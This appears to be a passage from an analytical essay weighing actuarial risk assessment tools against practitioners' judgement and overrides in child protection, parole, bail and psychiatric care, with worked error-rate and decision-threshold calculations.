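Wallace points out that clients' moods and circumstances change from day to day. Even a sunny day can make someone more receptive to a social worker's visit. A car accident, an unplanned pregnancy or the loss of a job may make an earlier assessment wrong. Without new information, the tool can only repeat the same calculation. Its errors may improve later assessments, but too late to help the clients it was wrong about.

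This is all true, but a practitioner without new information has the same problem. If the SARAT has reached the limit of prediction, its remaining errors come from events that nobody could have foreseen at the time of the assessment. A practitioner who learns something new, for example that a father lost his job yesterday, can enter it and run the tool again. Wallace recommends a new assessment when circumstances change significantly, and accepts that practitioners do not improve a tool's predictions by adjusting them.

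If the SARAT is instead right about almost everybody, its errors are rare and therefore hard to find. Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no result for each of 1,000 families. A practitioner reviews every result and reverses 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Ordinary tool | Near-perfect tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results before the review | 300 | 20 |
| Wrong results that the practitioner corrects | 240 | 16 |
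| Correct results that the practitioner reverses | 70 | 98 |
| **Wrong results after the review** | **130** | **102** |

The same practitioner more than halves the errors of the ordinary tool but makes the near-perfect tool five times worse. In general, if e is the tool's error rate, s is the share of wrong results that the practitioner reverses and f is the share of correct results that the practitioner reverses, the review reduces errors only when:

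s × e > f × (1 − e)

With the near-perfect tool, the practitioner would have to reverse fewer than 16 of the 980 correct results, or about 1.6 per cent. Few people are likely to be that careful and still notice most of the errors.

Wallace suggests practitioners could concentrate on the kind of error a tool makes more often. If a tool gives many more false alarms than false reassurances, for instance, they could check the high-risk results more closely. That would save time, but they would still have to work out which of those results were wrong.

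Practitioners are better placed to catch mistakes in the facts. Someone may have mixed up two children with the same name, or typed a child's age as 13 instead of 3. The tool would then calculate correctly from false information, and a caseworker who knew the family might notice the mistake immediately. The risk of error is therefore a good reason to have practitioners check the information that goes into the tool and to let clients correct it, but a much weaker reason to let practitioners change the forecast when the facts are right.

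### Circumstances that the rules do not cover

A formula uses facts that were often associated with the outcome in earlier cases, so it leaves out rare but important facts. Wallace thinks practitioners can write their own rules for situations that come up now and then. But once a rule works, the tool's designers can add it.

Events that nobody anticipated are a better example. Child abuse increased in North Carolina after Hurricane Floyd, probably because parents were under more stress and had less support. A tool based on data from before the hurricane could easily have underestimated the risk in families who had lost their homes.

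A practitioner who knows that a hurricane has raised a family's risk has information that the formula does not take into account. But without outcomes from similar disasters, the practitioner would have little basis for deciding whether the risk had gone from 5 to 6 per cent or from 5 to 20. Wallace wants practitioners to discuss such cases with colleagues, which might prevent some bad guesses but would not supply the missing data. Researchers could later measure the increase and update the tool, which would end the practitioner's advantage.

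But the SARAT's alerts cover only the mismatches its designers thought of, such as a client's sex or culture, and there would always be others. If the designers had not thought of hurricanes, for example, they would not have written an alert for them. Someone or something other than the formula therefore has to notice when the rules no longer fit. This could be the practitioner, but it could also be a supervisor, the client or another computer system.

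### The next day and the next ten years

The third practical argument concerns the client's current state. Wallace relies on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who held that professionals can develop good intuitions when the same patterns recur and they get good feedback on their judgements. A nurse who expects a patient to become violent tonight will know by morning whether that judgement was right, whereas a parole board member may wait years to find out. Wallace therefore thinks practitioners can judge the "here and now", including how a client will behave over the next few hours or days, and tools should make the long-term predictions. He says tools cannot assess a client's current state, except for measurements such as vital signs.

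But short-term tools already existed when he wrote this. Swinburne University of Technology's *Measuring aggression in mental health patients* (2016) describes the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA), a seven-item checklist that the psychologists James Ogloff and Michael Daffern developed in 2006. Nurses record which items applied to a patient during the past 24 hours, and the total gives the risk for the next 24. Daffern agrees with Wallace that a patient's current state is the best guide to the next day, but thinks a checklist can measure it.

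In *Predicting inpatient violence using an extended version of the Brøset-Violence-Checklist*, Abderhalden, Needham and colleagues (2006) compared nurses' judgement with a similar checklist in two groups of patients on psychiatric wards in Switzerland. Twice a day during each patient's first days in hospital, nurses recorded whether the patient was confused, irritable, boisterous, verbally threatening, physically threatening or attacking objects. They also marked a ten-centimetre line to show how likely they thought the patient was to attack someone within 12 hours.

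| | Development group | Test group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 219 | 300 |
| Physical attacks | 14 | 37 |
| AUC, checklist | 0.88 (0.76–0.99) | 0.86 (0.79–0.92) |
| AUC, nurses' own judgement | 0.93 (0.88–0.98) | 0.74 (0.65–0.83) |

The nurses did slightly better than the checklist in the development group, but with only 14 attacks the difference could easily be chance. In the test group the nurses did considerably worse, while the checklist was about as accurate as before.

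Prevention may explain part of the nurses' decline. Staff in the test group had instructions to plan preventive measures for patients with a high combined score, so a nurse who correctly expected an attack and prevented it would appear to have been wrong. When the researchers counted seclusion and forced medication as well as attacks, the nurses' AUC was 0.85 and the checklist's was 0.89. But the nurses recorded their own judgement on the same form as the checklist, which may have helped by reminding them what to look for.

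*Examination of the predictive validity of the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression* (Griffith, Daffern and Godber, 2013) compared 482 assessments using the DASA checklist with 997 unaided judgements by nurses in rural Victoria, Australia. Here too, the checklist score predicted aggression significantly better, both for the next shift and for the next 24 hours. When nurses gave their own judgement after completing the DASA, they were more accurate than without it but less accurate than the score alone. Daffern had helped to develop the DASA, so the study was not independent.

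Kahneman may still be right that people judge better over short periods. The Swiss nurses' AUCs of 0.74 and 0.93 are well above the 0.6 or so typical of unaided predictions of reoffending. But tools also do better over short periods. In a 2018 review by Ramesh and colleagues, listed in Swinburne University of Technology's *DASA Annotated Bibliography 2025* (2025), the median AUC was 0.83 for tools that predict violence within 24 hours and 0.68 for longer-term tools. *The predictive validity of the V-RISK-10 and BVC among involuntarily admitted patients* (Kös, Bräunig and Hausam, 2024) found that in Berlin the Brøset checklist was better than the V-RISK-10, another screening tool, at predicting short-term events but worse at predicting long-term ones.

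None of these checklists is close to perfect. *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings* (Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 88,124 DASA scores for 3,819 patients in Toronto, independently of the tool's developers. The AUC was 0.73, and a violent incident followed the highest scores only about 5 per cent of the time, even with verbal aggression counted as violence. Staff probably prevented some incidents. In a Finnish study in the Swinburne bibliography, staff took at least one preventive measure after 91 per cent of high scores.

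The patient's age may matter too. *Instruments for Short‐Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment* (Väätäinen, Björkqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.69 for the DASA among adolescents. Its youth version and two other tools had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.95, but the review found only nine studies and could not identify the best tool.

Some evidence suggests that using a checklist can reduce aggression. In a randomised trial from 2021, also in the Swinburne bibliography, nurses on two secure wards for men used an electronic DASA with a protocol for preventing aggression. The odds of an aggressive incident fell by 44 per cent, and the odds of giving extra medication by 36 per cent. The trial had only 77 patients, too few to show an effect on physical attacks, and it could not separate the checklist's effect from the protocol's.

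The short-term checklists still depend on a nurse to observe the patient and judge, for example, whether he is irritable or merely tired, which last year's file can't show. These observations can be biased. In a study of 7,424 Canadian patients, Dharma and colleagues found that, among patients who did not go on to become violent, staff were about twice as likely to have rated those brought in by police as high-risk. The evidence therefore supports Wallace's claim that practitioners are needed to assess a client's current state, but not his claim that they should make the short-term forecast.

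Sometimes no forecast is necessary. A caseworker who had seen Ebony starving would have had to get her to a doctor, whatever a tool predicted about the following year. Wallace also counts a family's strengths and ability to cope as part of its current state, and the ward studies did not test how well practitioners judge these.

### What AI has changed since 2013

Some of the limits Wallace described were limits of the software of his time. He compared how the SARAT would use a client's story to how an email service scans messages for words connected with advertisements. He did not think such a tool could make sense of exceptional circumstances in a narrative as a practitioner can.

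As well as searching for words, language models can now summarise a long case file, compare accounts written years apart and point out that a grandmother who used to look after the children has moved away. Perron and colleagues tested a narrower task, identifying types of drug, but they used child welfare records, the kind of written record that older tools did not use. *An analysis of Chinese nursing electronic medical records to predict violence* applied text mining and machine learning to nurses' records. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined patients' histories with nurses' observations in hospital. Such a model uses both the long-term information that Wallace assigned to tools and the current information that he assigned to practitioners.

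A language model might have helped Ebony by showing the manager what the department already knew about her. But somebody would still have had to go next door, or into her room, and look at her, because even better software can't make up for an observation nobody has made.

Noticing that a rule does not fit also no longer requires a person. A current language model would very probably understand that a boy lost in the bush has no street address to give. It may be less reliable when the mismatch is harder to see. In Zhang and Coston's tests, the newer models usually recognised that child welfare records gave a misleading picture of risk, but without a hint they seldom wrote a program that dealt with the problem. Later models may not have this weakness.

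However, a system that can set aside its own rules has a disadvantage. An actuarial tool gives the same result for the same facts, and anyone can check the calculation. If a language model treats a family as an exception, its output is closer to a practitioner's unstructured judgement. An organisation would need to test those exceptions as Meehl wanted to test clinicians' insights, by counting how often they turned out to be right.

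Better AI will not remove errors that come from chance or supply data about a kind of disaster that has never happened. Practitioners face the same limits, so neither is a reason to prefer their forecasts.

Wallace's remaining practical claim is that the SARAT could not involve clients in a meaningful way, because it could only collect their information and calculate a result. This was not entirely true of real systems even in 2013, when Watson could take account of a patient's wish to avoid hair loss. AI chatbots can now ask follow-up questions, explain an assessment in plain language and respond when the client disagrees.

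Clients' self-reports can also improve a forecast. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* studied 1,818 emergency department patients and found that machine-learning models using a short patient questionnaire significantly improved predictions of attempts over the next one and six months. The models did especially well when they also used health records, clinicians' assessments or both. A clinician's opinion may therefore be useful as an input to a formula, even if the clinician does not make the final prediction.

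But meaningful involvement requires more than a good conversation. Wallace gives the example of a child protection service that has removed children from their parents. The parents may not be able to reverse the removal, but they can negotiate supervised contact. A chatbot could explain the options and record what the parents want. It could promise them a visit every Saturday only if the service gave it the authority to do so and found someone to supervise. Making the software better at conversation would not settle whether it should have that authority, because that is a question about who should make decisions.

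## Exceptional cases and changes to the tool's result

Most services that use a risk assessment tool let staff depart from its result in some cases. Meehl gave the best-known example of a good reason to do so. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

### What makes a broken leg a good reason

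The example is convincing because a broken leg is easy to verify and would keep almost anyone at home, however much they like films. Its absence from the formula is also easy to explain, since broken legs are so rare that the researchers may never have seen one in their data.

In a few risk assessment cases, the assessor knows something that matters more than anything on the scale. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, mentions a man who tells the assessor he plans to reoffend and a man with severe mobility impairments.

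Every case has something unusual about it, so a practitioner who dislikes a result can nearly always find a reason to change it. A prisoner may have a new girlfriend, or his offence may have been especially cruel. Such facts might matter, but they are far from enough to predict what he will do. They may also add little to what the tool already measures. Risk factors tend to occur together, so a man with one that the tool leaves out probably has others that it includes. According to Helmus, this is why most scales have only 10 to 20 items.

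Helmus's main example is the number of victims. Assessors often argue that a scale underestimates a man's risk because it counts only his charges or convictions, and he has many more victims than his record shows. This is too common to count as a broken leg. Men convicted of sexual offences report, on average, 2 to 10 times as many victims as their records suggest.

The number of victims may also be a poor measure of a man's history. Hanson and Thornton found in 2003 that men sentenced for several sexual offences at once were no more likely to reoffend than men sentenced for one. The number of separate occasions on which courts had sentenced a man for sexual offences predicted reoffending slightly better than his number of charges or convictions. One possible reason is that a man who offends again after a sentence has shown that punishment does not stop him, whereas a man with many victims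 before his first arrest has not yet been punished. A very large number of victims might still justify a higher estimate than the scale gives, but nobody knows how large it would have to be.

### The break-even point

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no forecasts and is right in 95 of 100 cases. A practitioner reverses ten of its forecasts, three of which were wrong and seven right. This corrects three errors but creates seven new ones. Errors rise from five to nine, and accuracy falls from 95 to 91 per cent, even though the practitioner found three of the tool's five mistakes.

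In general, if a practitioner reverses r results and c of those results were wrong, the number of correct results changes by:

c − (r − c) = 2c − r

This is positive only when c is more than half of r, so reversals improve accuracy only when more than half of them are correct. In the example, the tool had made five errors, so the practitioner could not have improved on it by reversing ten results. Even if those ten had included all five errors, the other five reversals would have introduced five new ones, leaving accuracy at 95 per cent.

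Before the practitioner notices anything special about a case, the odds are 19 to 1 that the tool is right. A fact therefore justifies reversing the tool's result only if it is more than 19 times as common in cases where the tool is wrong as in cases where it is right. A broken leg would easily pass this test. A fact that was three times as common when the tool was wrong would raise the chance of an error from 5 per cent to only about 14 per cent, so the practitioner should leave the result alone.

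If a tool is right in only 70 of 100 cases, the fact needs to be only about 2.3 times as common when the tool is wrong as when it is right. So if practitioners cannot improve on today's tools, they are unlikely to improve on the SARAT.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A child protection service might accept several unnecessary visits to prevent one serious injury. It could then be worth reversing a low-risk result even if the reversal is probably wrong. But the service could also lower the score above which it visits every family, without asking staff to guess which results are mistaken.

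### Four reasons to forbid adjustments

Practitioners who disagree with a tool's result can make an adjustment, which means changing the score or the item ratings behind it. They can also make an override, which means keeping the score but choosing a different risk level or action.

Quinsey and his colleagues once accepted adjustments of up to 10 per cent when there were compelling reasons. They later rejected all adjustments, for four reasons that Wallace sets out:

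1. Adjustments do not improve the tool's predictions and often make them less reliable.
2. Practitioners tend to re-rate facts that the tool has already counted, or to add facts that they personally consider important. This brings back the kind of judgement that the tool was supposed to replace.
3. Mixing the two methods contaminates the assessment, because "actuarial methods are too good and clinical judgement too poor".
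4. Practitioners make changes too often, and the circumstances that prompt them are often more relevant to how much supervision or help a person needs.

The argument about contamination depends on the evidence about accuracy, because nobody would have much reason to object to the mixture if adjusted scores predicted better. The complaint about overuse alone might justify limiting the number of changes instead of banning them. The old 10 per cent rule limited the size of each change, so it would not have stopped practitioners from making small changes to nearly every score.

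The point about supervision is the most useful in practice, because it lets practitioners use what they know about a person to plan his supervision instead of changing his score. Suppose Paul is out on parole and his probation officer hears that he has started drinking again. The officer can see him every week and arrange treatment without changing his 8 points on the SORAG. Another man with 8 points might need a different plan, such as help finding work.

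### Wallace's compromise

Wallace thinks these arguments justify taking away practitioners' authority to change the score. But he would still let them override the result if someone has misapplied the tool, or if acting on the result would be unfair or harmful.

Misapplication includes the out-of-scope and outdated assessments that the SARAT's warnings and reminders are meant to catch. If a new assessment is unlikely to solve the problem, Wallace wants the practitioner to record the original result and the concern about it, then consider a different action.

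Wallace's examples of unfairness are mostly about who gets assessed. Staff might bypass the tool for a client they know while using the full procedure for everyone else, or use it routinely on socially disadvantaged men because they assume such men are more violent. His example of harm is a prisoner with a moderate risk of reoffending whose rehabilitation would suffer if he spent more time in prison.

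The compromise keeps the original score on file, so researchers can later check whether the overrides were wise. Its weakness is that the exception for harm could let practitioners rely on their own forecasts again. The claim that more time in prison will undermine a man's rehabilitation is partly a prediction about whether he will reoffend. A parole board member who just has a good feeling about a prisoner could describe it as concern for his wellbeing.

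One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the reason would still apply if the score were exactly right. A prisoner's duty to care for his sick mother would still be a reason to consider releasing him, but the board member's feeling that the prisoner has changed would not, because it is a reason to think the score is wrong.

Wallace also wants practitioners to use discretion in borderline cases. Paul's score is one point below the next band, and a second rater could easily have put him in it. Discretion does little harm here, even though the practitioner has no special ability to tell which band is correct. When a person's risk is close to the point at which the decision would change, neither choice has a much worse expected outcome than the other, so it is reasonable to let other considerations decide.

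### What happens when staff override a score

The Level of Service tools, which prison and probation services use to predict reoffending, formally allow staff to override the result. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) studied the records of 40,539 people assessed with the version used in Ontario. Staff had overridden the result for 15.4 per cent of them, and had raised the risk level in 94.1 per cent of these cases. The adjusted risk levels generally predicted reoffending less accurately than the original results. The use of overrides also varied with people's gender, race and offence.

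Wormith received royalties from a related tool, but other researchers have also found that overrides reduce accuracy. Helmus cites a 2009 meta-analysis by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, who found three studies of clinicians who were allowed to override a scale, and accuracy fell in all three. In 2012, Wormith and colleagues studied more than 24,000 people with non-sexual offences and more than 1,900 with sexual offences. Overrides made predictions of general, violent and sexual reoffending less accurate in both groups, and the loss of accuracy was greater for people with sexual offences. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern among juveniles.

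Training may not solve the problem. Guay and Parent (2018) studied a service that had taught its staff about this research and asked them to use overrides sparingly, for example in no more than 5 per cent of cases. The staff raised and lowered risk levels about equally often, so they seem to have avoided the usual bias towards caution. Even so, the original scores predicted reoffending better than the risk levels after overrides.

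Group decisions did no better in Minnesota, which counts against Wallace's proposal that practitioners should deliberate together. Duwe and Rocque (2018) followed 441 people released from the state's prisons in 2012. Staff had scored each case on an actuarial scale for sexual reoffending, the MnSOST-3. A committee then considered the score along with any other information it thought relevant, and agreed on a risk level. Its members were the prison warden, a police representative, a treatment professional, an experienced caseworker and a victim services specialist. The risk level from the scale alone was strongly related to later arrests for sexual offences, but the committee's level had little or no relationship with them.

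These studies may exaggerate the damage, because closer supervision of people with raised risk levels may have prevented some offences, just as the Swiss nurses may have prevented some attacks. Closer supervision is less likely to explain Guay and Parent's results, because staff in that study also lowered many levels. Nor can it explain why practitioners rarely agree on when to override. In 2007, Hanson and colleagues measured this agreement at 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.87 for the SORAG totals in Belgium. If two officers with the same file seldom agree that it is exceptional, their overrides probably depend more on the officer than on the case.

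Helmus suggests several reasons why overrides fail. Practitioners may give too much weight to a fact that the scale has mostly covered already, or they may be influenced by something irrelevant, such as disgust at a sexual offence. Overrides that lower the risk level may be more accurate than those that raise it. Wormith and colleagues found some early evidence of this, but staff had lowered the risk level in too few cases for a firm conclusion.

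Helmus concludes that practitioners should never override the result of an actuarial scale, but still thinks an assessment needs professional judgement. Someone has to decide whether a scale suits the person being assessed. In 2021, for example, there was no validated actuarial tool for women with sexual offences. Someone also has to relate the result to the court's question. The Static-99R estimates the chance of a new charge or conviction for any sexual offence within five years, but a court may want to know whether a man will ever commit a violent sexual offence against a stranger, detected or not.

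An assessor's final opinion may therefore differ from the scale's figure. Helmus recommends giving the most weight to actuarial scales and keeping the assessor's own judgement separate from their results. Except in truly exceptional cases, facts outside the scale should count for "some but not a lot". The final opinion could contain the same mistakes as an override, but a judge who sees both the opinion and the scale's figure can ask what justifies the difference. The judge can't do this when the assessor has changed the score without saying so.

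An assessor who doubts a result can also score the person on a second scale. Different scales for sexual reoffending each add a little information, and Helmus thinks averaging their results is usually sensible if the scales are about equally good. If both scales give a similar figure, the assessor has less reason to trust an impression that contradicts it.

### Why risk levels go up

Interviews with British practitioners help explain why most overrides in Ontario raised the risk rating. *In defence of actuarialism* draws on fieldwork, completed in 2011, that included interviews with 29 practitioners in forensic social work, mental health social work or probation in northern England. Some had used their own judgement to raise a person's risk above the actuarial score. Critics had often blamed actuarial tools for making social work too cautious, and this finding gives little support to the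 hope many had that a return to personal judgement would help.

A probation officer described a man with a low score who did not meet the criteria for high risk. The officer had a worrying feeling about him and "upped him to high risk". The man eventually went back to prison. A mental health social worker described the same approach: "The tool might say something else, but you know them". Another probation officer admitted that staff judged the same offender differently depending on whether they got on with him.

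Fear of blame was a major reason. Practitioners worried about newspaper coverage and inquiries, and some doubted that their managers would protect them. Everybody would know if they released someone who then hurt a person. With detention, as one forensic social worker put it, "You might make the wrong decision, but you wouldn't know," because nobody could ever prove that the person would have been harmless.

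The same fear made it harder to lower a risk level. One probation officer said it would be very hard to justify saying that a man with a 70 per cent score would be all right, because the decision could "come back to haunt you". A tool can therefore protect practitioners who follow it, but they seem to have less protection when they think a score is too high than when they think it is too low.

A study of 29 people is too small to show how often this happens, and British practice may have changed since 2011. But the explanation fits the much larger study in Ontario, where staff raised about 16 risk levels for every one they lowered. If the explanation is right, a service that wants better overrides should examine increases at least as carefully as reductions, because practitioners already have a strong personal reason to think hard before lowering a risk level.

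### Judges and pretrial tools

American judges often receive a risk score when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial, and they can usually depart from it. In a randomised trial in Philadelphia in the 1980s, Goldkamp and Gottfredson tested bail guidelines with 1,800 defendants. Judges usually agreed with the guidelines, but when they departed from them, they tended to be stricter. The guidelines made judges more likely to release lower-risk defendants but did not change the overall use of detention. As the political climate changed, judges began to override the guidelines very often, and detention increased.

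Megan Stevenson (2018) examined the records of more than a million defendants in Kentucky. Releases rose by about 4 per cent after a law required judges to consider a risk tool. The effect then faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Neither result shows whether the judges' departures were mistakes. To find out, researchers have to compare the outcomes with what would have happened if the judges had followed the tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did this for bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that it lacked.

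Some judges can recognise real exceptions, but a court that gives every judge the same freedom to override the tool will get mostly bad overrides. It could instead record each judge's overrides and their outcomes to learn which judges override well. That would take a long time, because a single judge may rarely override the tool and nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released.

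The value of departing from a tool's result also depends on how good the tool is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations were worse than the decisions of judges acting alone. Judges may be right to ignore a poor recommendation.

Introducing a tool may have little effect on the number of people in custody, because judges and other officials can depart from its result. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) covers 22 studies with 1,444,499 people accused or convicted of crimes. The studies, almost all from the United States, compared people who were assessed with a tool to people who were not. All of the tools seemed to leave some discretion over the final risk judgement.

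In the studies that the researchers could combine, the odds of detention or another restrictive placement were 37 per cent lower with a tool (odds ratio 0.63). If half of the defendants would otherwise have been detained, that reduction would bring the share down to about 39 per cent. But 13 of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias. Many compared different groups of people before and after a tool came into use, and some places introduced other measures to reduce detention at the same time. Without the studies at serious risk of bias, the odds ratio was 0.70 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.122).

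Results also differ widely between places, which the average does not show. In one study of young offenders, placements fell from 46 or 47 per cent to between 31 and 33 per cent at sites that had often used them. At a site that had rarely used them, they rose from 8 to 21 per cent. Some staff did not use the tools at all. At one site, staff assessed only 42 per cent of the young people they should have assessed.

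The effect was clearer for people at low risk. Five of the six studies that reported results by risk level found fewer placements for them, while the results for people at high risk were mixed. This would make sense if judges and other officials are reassured by a low-risk rating but are reluctant to release anyone who looks dangerous.

Officials can also change the tool itself. After a widely reported Florida case in which an adolescent allegedly murdered a British tourist, the courts broadened their criteria for detention and apparently altered the risk tool to match. Unlike an override of one person's result, such a change affects everyone staff assess afterwards.

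### Child protection screeners

Child protection screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect their service should investigate. They often know something important that the tool omits, because some of these tools leave out the new allegation. A family with no history might get a low score on the day a teacher reports a serious burn. A screener who sends that report for investigation anyway has a much better reason to override the tool than an officer who re-rates a man's criminal record, which the tool has already counted.

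Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a risk assessment tool in a large county in the western United States. The tool uses 460 facts from existing records to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and gives a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers discuss each report for about 15 minutes. They can dismiss it, send it for an informal assessment or order a formal investigation. The county introduced the score in December 2021 as extra information and told teams to hold their discussions as before.

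Because of a technical problem, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. This gave the researchers a quasi-experiment, which is a comparison like a trial but without random assignment. They had about 130,000 records, each for one child in one report, but their main analyses used only 6,845.

Teams that used the score took up fewer low-risk reports and were more likely to send low-risk families for the informal assessment. The score did not make them take up more high-risk reports, and its effects faded over time. The screeners may have learned from it or started to ignore it.

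The evidence for these effects is weak. In the simplest analysis, using the score reduced the chance of taking up a low-risk report by 13 percentage points more than it did for a very-low-risk report. With all the controls, the difference fell to 7 points and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. Another analysis, of 22,792 records, compared reports with and without an available score. It showed no extra reduction for low-risk reports, and high-risk reports became relatively more likely to be taken up.

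The comparison between mornings and afternoons has problems too. Ideally, the researchers would have measured how decisions changed in each session after the score arrived. The abstract describes this design, but according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made it impossible. The sessions also differed in other ways. After the score arrived, morning teams took up 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average risk was about the same. If seeing the score reduced the number of cases taken up, something else must have raised the morning figure.

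Haim and Vaithianathan also report that a policy based on the score would have predicted removals from home better than the screeners' decisions did. But the screeners' job was to decide whether the new allegation met the legal standard for action, not to predict removals. The service itself also decides which children to remove.

A randomised field trial by Grimon and Mills (2025) provides stronger evidence that a tool can help screeners. Haim and Vaithianathan report that giving workers in the trial a similar tool made the service's interventions more accurate overall, reduced the number of child injuries recorded by hospitals, and narrowed racial and economic gaps in intervention. This is a good reason to give screeners a score, but it does not justify making the score binding, because the workers kept their discretion throughout and the trial therefore tested the tool and worker together.

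Screeners can also notice when a score is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused screeners to see some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that they were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

This result is compatible with the research on overrides in prisons and probation. The Allegheny screeners had miscalculated scores, which they could compare with details of the allegation and the family. Staff in Ontario mostly had correctly calculated scores and tried to improve on them. Practitioners seem to be much better at noticing that a tool has malfunctioned than at improving on the predictions of one that is working properly.

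Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that a service could take up every high-risk report unless the screening team decides otherwise and gives its reasons. The team could still act on a serious allegation against a family with a low score. Written reasons would let the service check which kinds of exception turn out to be justified, but it would need to look for both reports wrongly dismissed and reports wrongly taken up. If it examined only cases where a child came to harm after the team dismissed a high-risk report, screeners would soon stop dismissing them.

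## From a probability to a decision: thresholds and competing values

Child protection screeners who see a score from 1 to 20 still have to decide which scores are high enough to justify an investigation. They would have to decide this even if the tool were more accurate. Similarly, if a parole board knew from the SARAT that Paul's risk of committing another violent offence was exactly 39 per cent, its members could still disagree about whether to release him.

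### Where the threshold comes from

The board's mistake can be a false positive, here a needless detention, or a false negative, here a missed case. Let D be the harm of a needless detention, M the harm of a missed case and p the man's risk. The expected harm of holding him is (1 − p)D, and the expected harm of releasing him is pM. Holding him does less expected harm when:

pM > (1 − p)D

which is the same as:

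p > D / (D + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability above which the board should act. It depends only on how bad one mistake is compared with the other.

| How much a missed case counts | Threshold | Decision about Paul (39%) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much as a needless detention | 80% | Release |
| The same | 50% | Release |
| Twice as much | 33% | Hold |
| Four times as much | 20% | Hold |
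| Nine times as much | 10% | Hold |

Paul's risk is the same in every row, but the decision changes once a missed case counts about 1.6 times as much as a needless detention (0.61 / 0.39).

It may be easier to judge a threshold by thinking about the people it affects. Of 100 men with a 20 per cent risk, 80 would not reoffend. A board that held all 100 would keep four of these men in prison for every man who would have attacked someone. Anyone who finds this unacceptable wants a higher threshold.

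The formula needs a calibrated probability, because a correct ranking does not show whether Paul's risk is above 20 per cent.

The economists Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, give a more general version for a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively. In their version, D is how much worse off the treatment leaves a patient who would have stayed well, and M is how much better off it leaves a patient who would have become ill. M therefore includes only harm that the treatment would prevent.

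An American guideline on breast cancer recommends routine monitoring for women whose predicted risk of invasive cancer in the next five years is below 1.7 per cent, and some form of more aggressive care for women above that threshold. By the formula, 1.7 per cent is the right threshold if failing to act for a woman who would develop cancer is about 58 times as bad as acting needlessly. But more aggressive care can mean anything from extra mammograms to a drug such as tamoxifen or the preventive removal of a breast. These do very different amounts of harm to a woman who would have stayed well, so one threshold cannot suit them all.

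A patient can help choose her own threshold because she bears the harm of either mistake. In parole, the prisoner bears the harm of being detained needlessly, but someone else bears most of the harm if he is released and reoffends, so the board cannot set the threshold by asking either of them.

### Better forecasts and better decisions

Manski and Sheshinski use this reasoning to question what the long line of studies comparing formulas with clinicians has shown. Psychologists compared the two methods' risk assessments, but not how well each method judged the expected benefit of a treatment, which also depends on what patients want.

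Even with a single threshold, the size of a forecast error is a poor guide to the harm it does. In the following example, the threshold is 20 per cent and one needless detention counts as one unit of harm.

| Invented prisoner | True risk | Estimated risk | Decision | Extra expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 39% | 85% | Hold (right) | 0 |
| Ben | 22% | 18% | Release (wrong) | 0.1 |
| Carl | 60% | 15% | Release (wrong) | 2.0 |

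The estimates for Adam and Carl are almost equally inaccurate, but only Carl's leads to a bad decision. Ben's estimate is nearly right and still leads to the wrong decision, although this does little harm because his risk is so close to the threshold.

Many studies tested yes-or-no predictions, which may reveal little about the probability the psychologist had in mind. If a psychologist thinks both kinds of mistake are equally bad, "he will not reoffend" means only that the psychologist puts the risk below 50 per cent. A board with a threshold of 20 per cent needs to know whether the psychologist means 10 per cent or 45 per cent.

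Manski and Sheshinski conclude that this research is not enough to show that doctors should always follow guidelines. The research is still a good reason to use the better forecast.

### What a risk figure leaves out

Wallace gives the example of a woman who has harmed one of her children and is about to give birth again. Her baby may be in danger, but she has worked hard to control her anger and become a better parent. The child protection service has to decide whether to remove the baby at birth. An accurate risk figure would not include the attachment mother and baby might lose or the damage a removal can do. These losses occur even if the baby really was in danger, so the service has to count them against justified removals as well as needless ones.

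A parole board has to consider what release would mean to a prisoner who could rejoin his family and start a job. If family and work lower his risk, a good tool's estimate may already include that effect, but they also matter to him and his children for other reasons. According to Wallace, the New South Wales parole authority also has to consider public confidence in the justice system and the views of victims. Two board members could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much a victim's wishes should count.

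Near the end of life, even a forecast that is certain may not settle what to do. A tool could correctly predict that an elderly patient with pneumonia will die without antibiotics. Whether doctors should prolong the patient's life depends on the quality of that life and on what the patient wants.

A board can account for some of these values by raising or lowering D or M in the formula. But using the formula means accepting that enough of one harm can always outweigh another. Someone who believes that the state should never imprison people for crimes they have not yet committed does not accept this, and would object to detention even at a risk of 100 per cent.

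Thresholds also help show when an assessment is pointless, because if no possible result could move a person's risk across the threshold, the assessment cannot change the decision. One of Wallace's examples is genetic testing for diabetes, which is unlikely to change a patient's treatment. He also cites a 2012 study of tests that hospital doctors ordered on the day a patient was due to leave. Nobody had read 47 per cent of the results before the patient went home, and 41 per cent were still unread two months later. An unnecessary assessment of a family is worse than an unnecessary blood test, because the family loses privacy and the service keeps the record for years.

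### Predicting harm and preventing it

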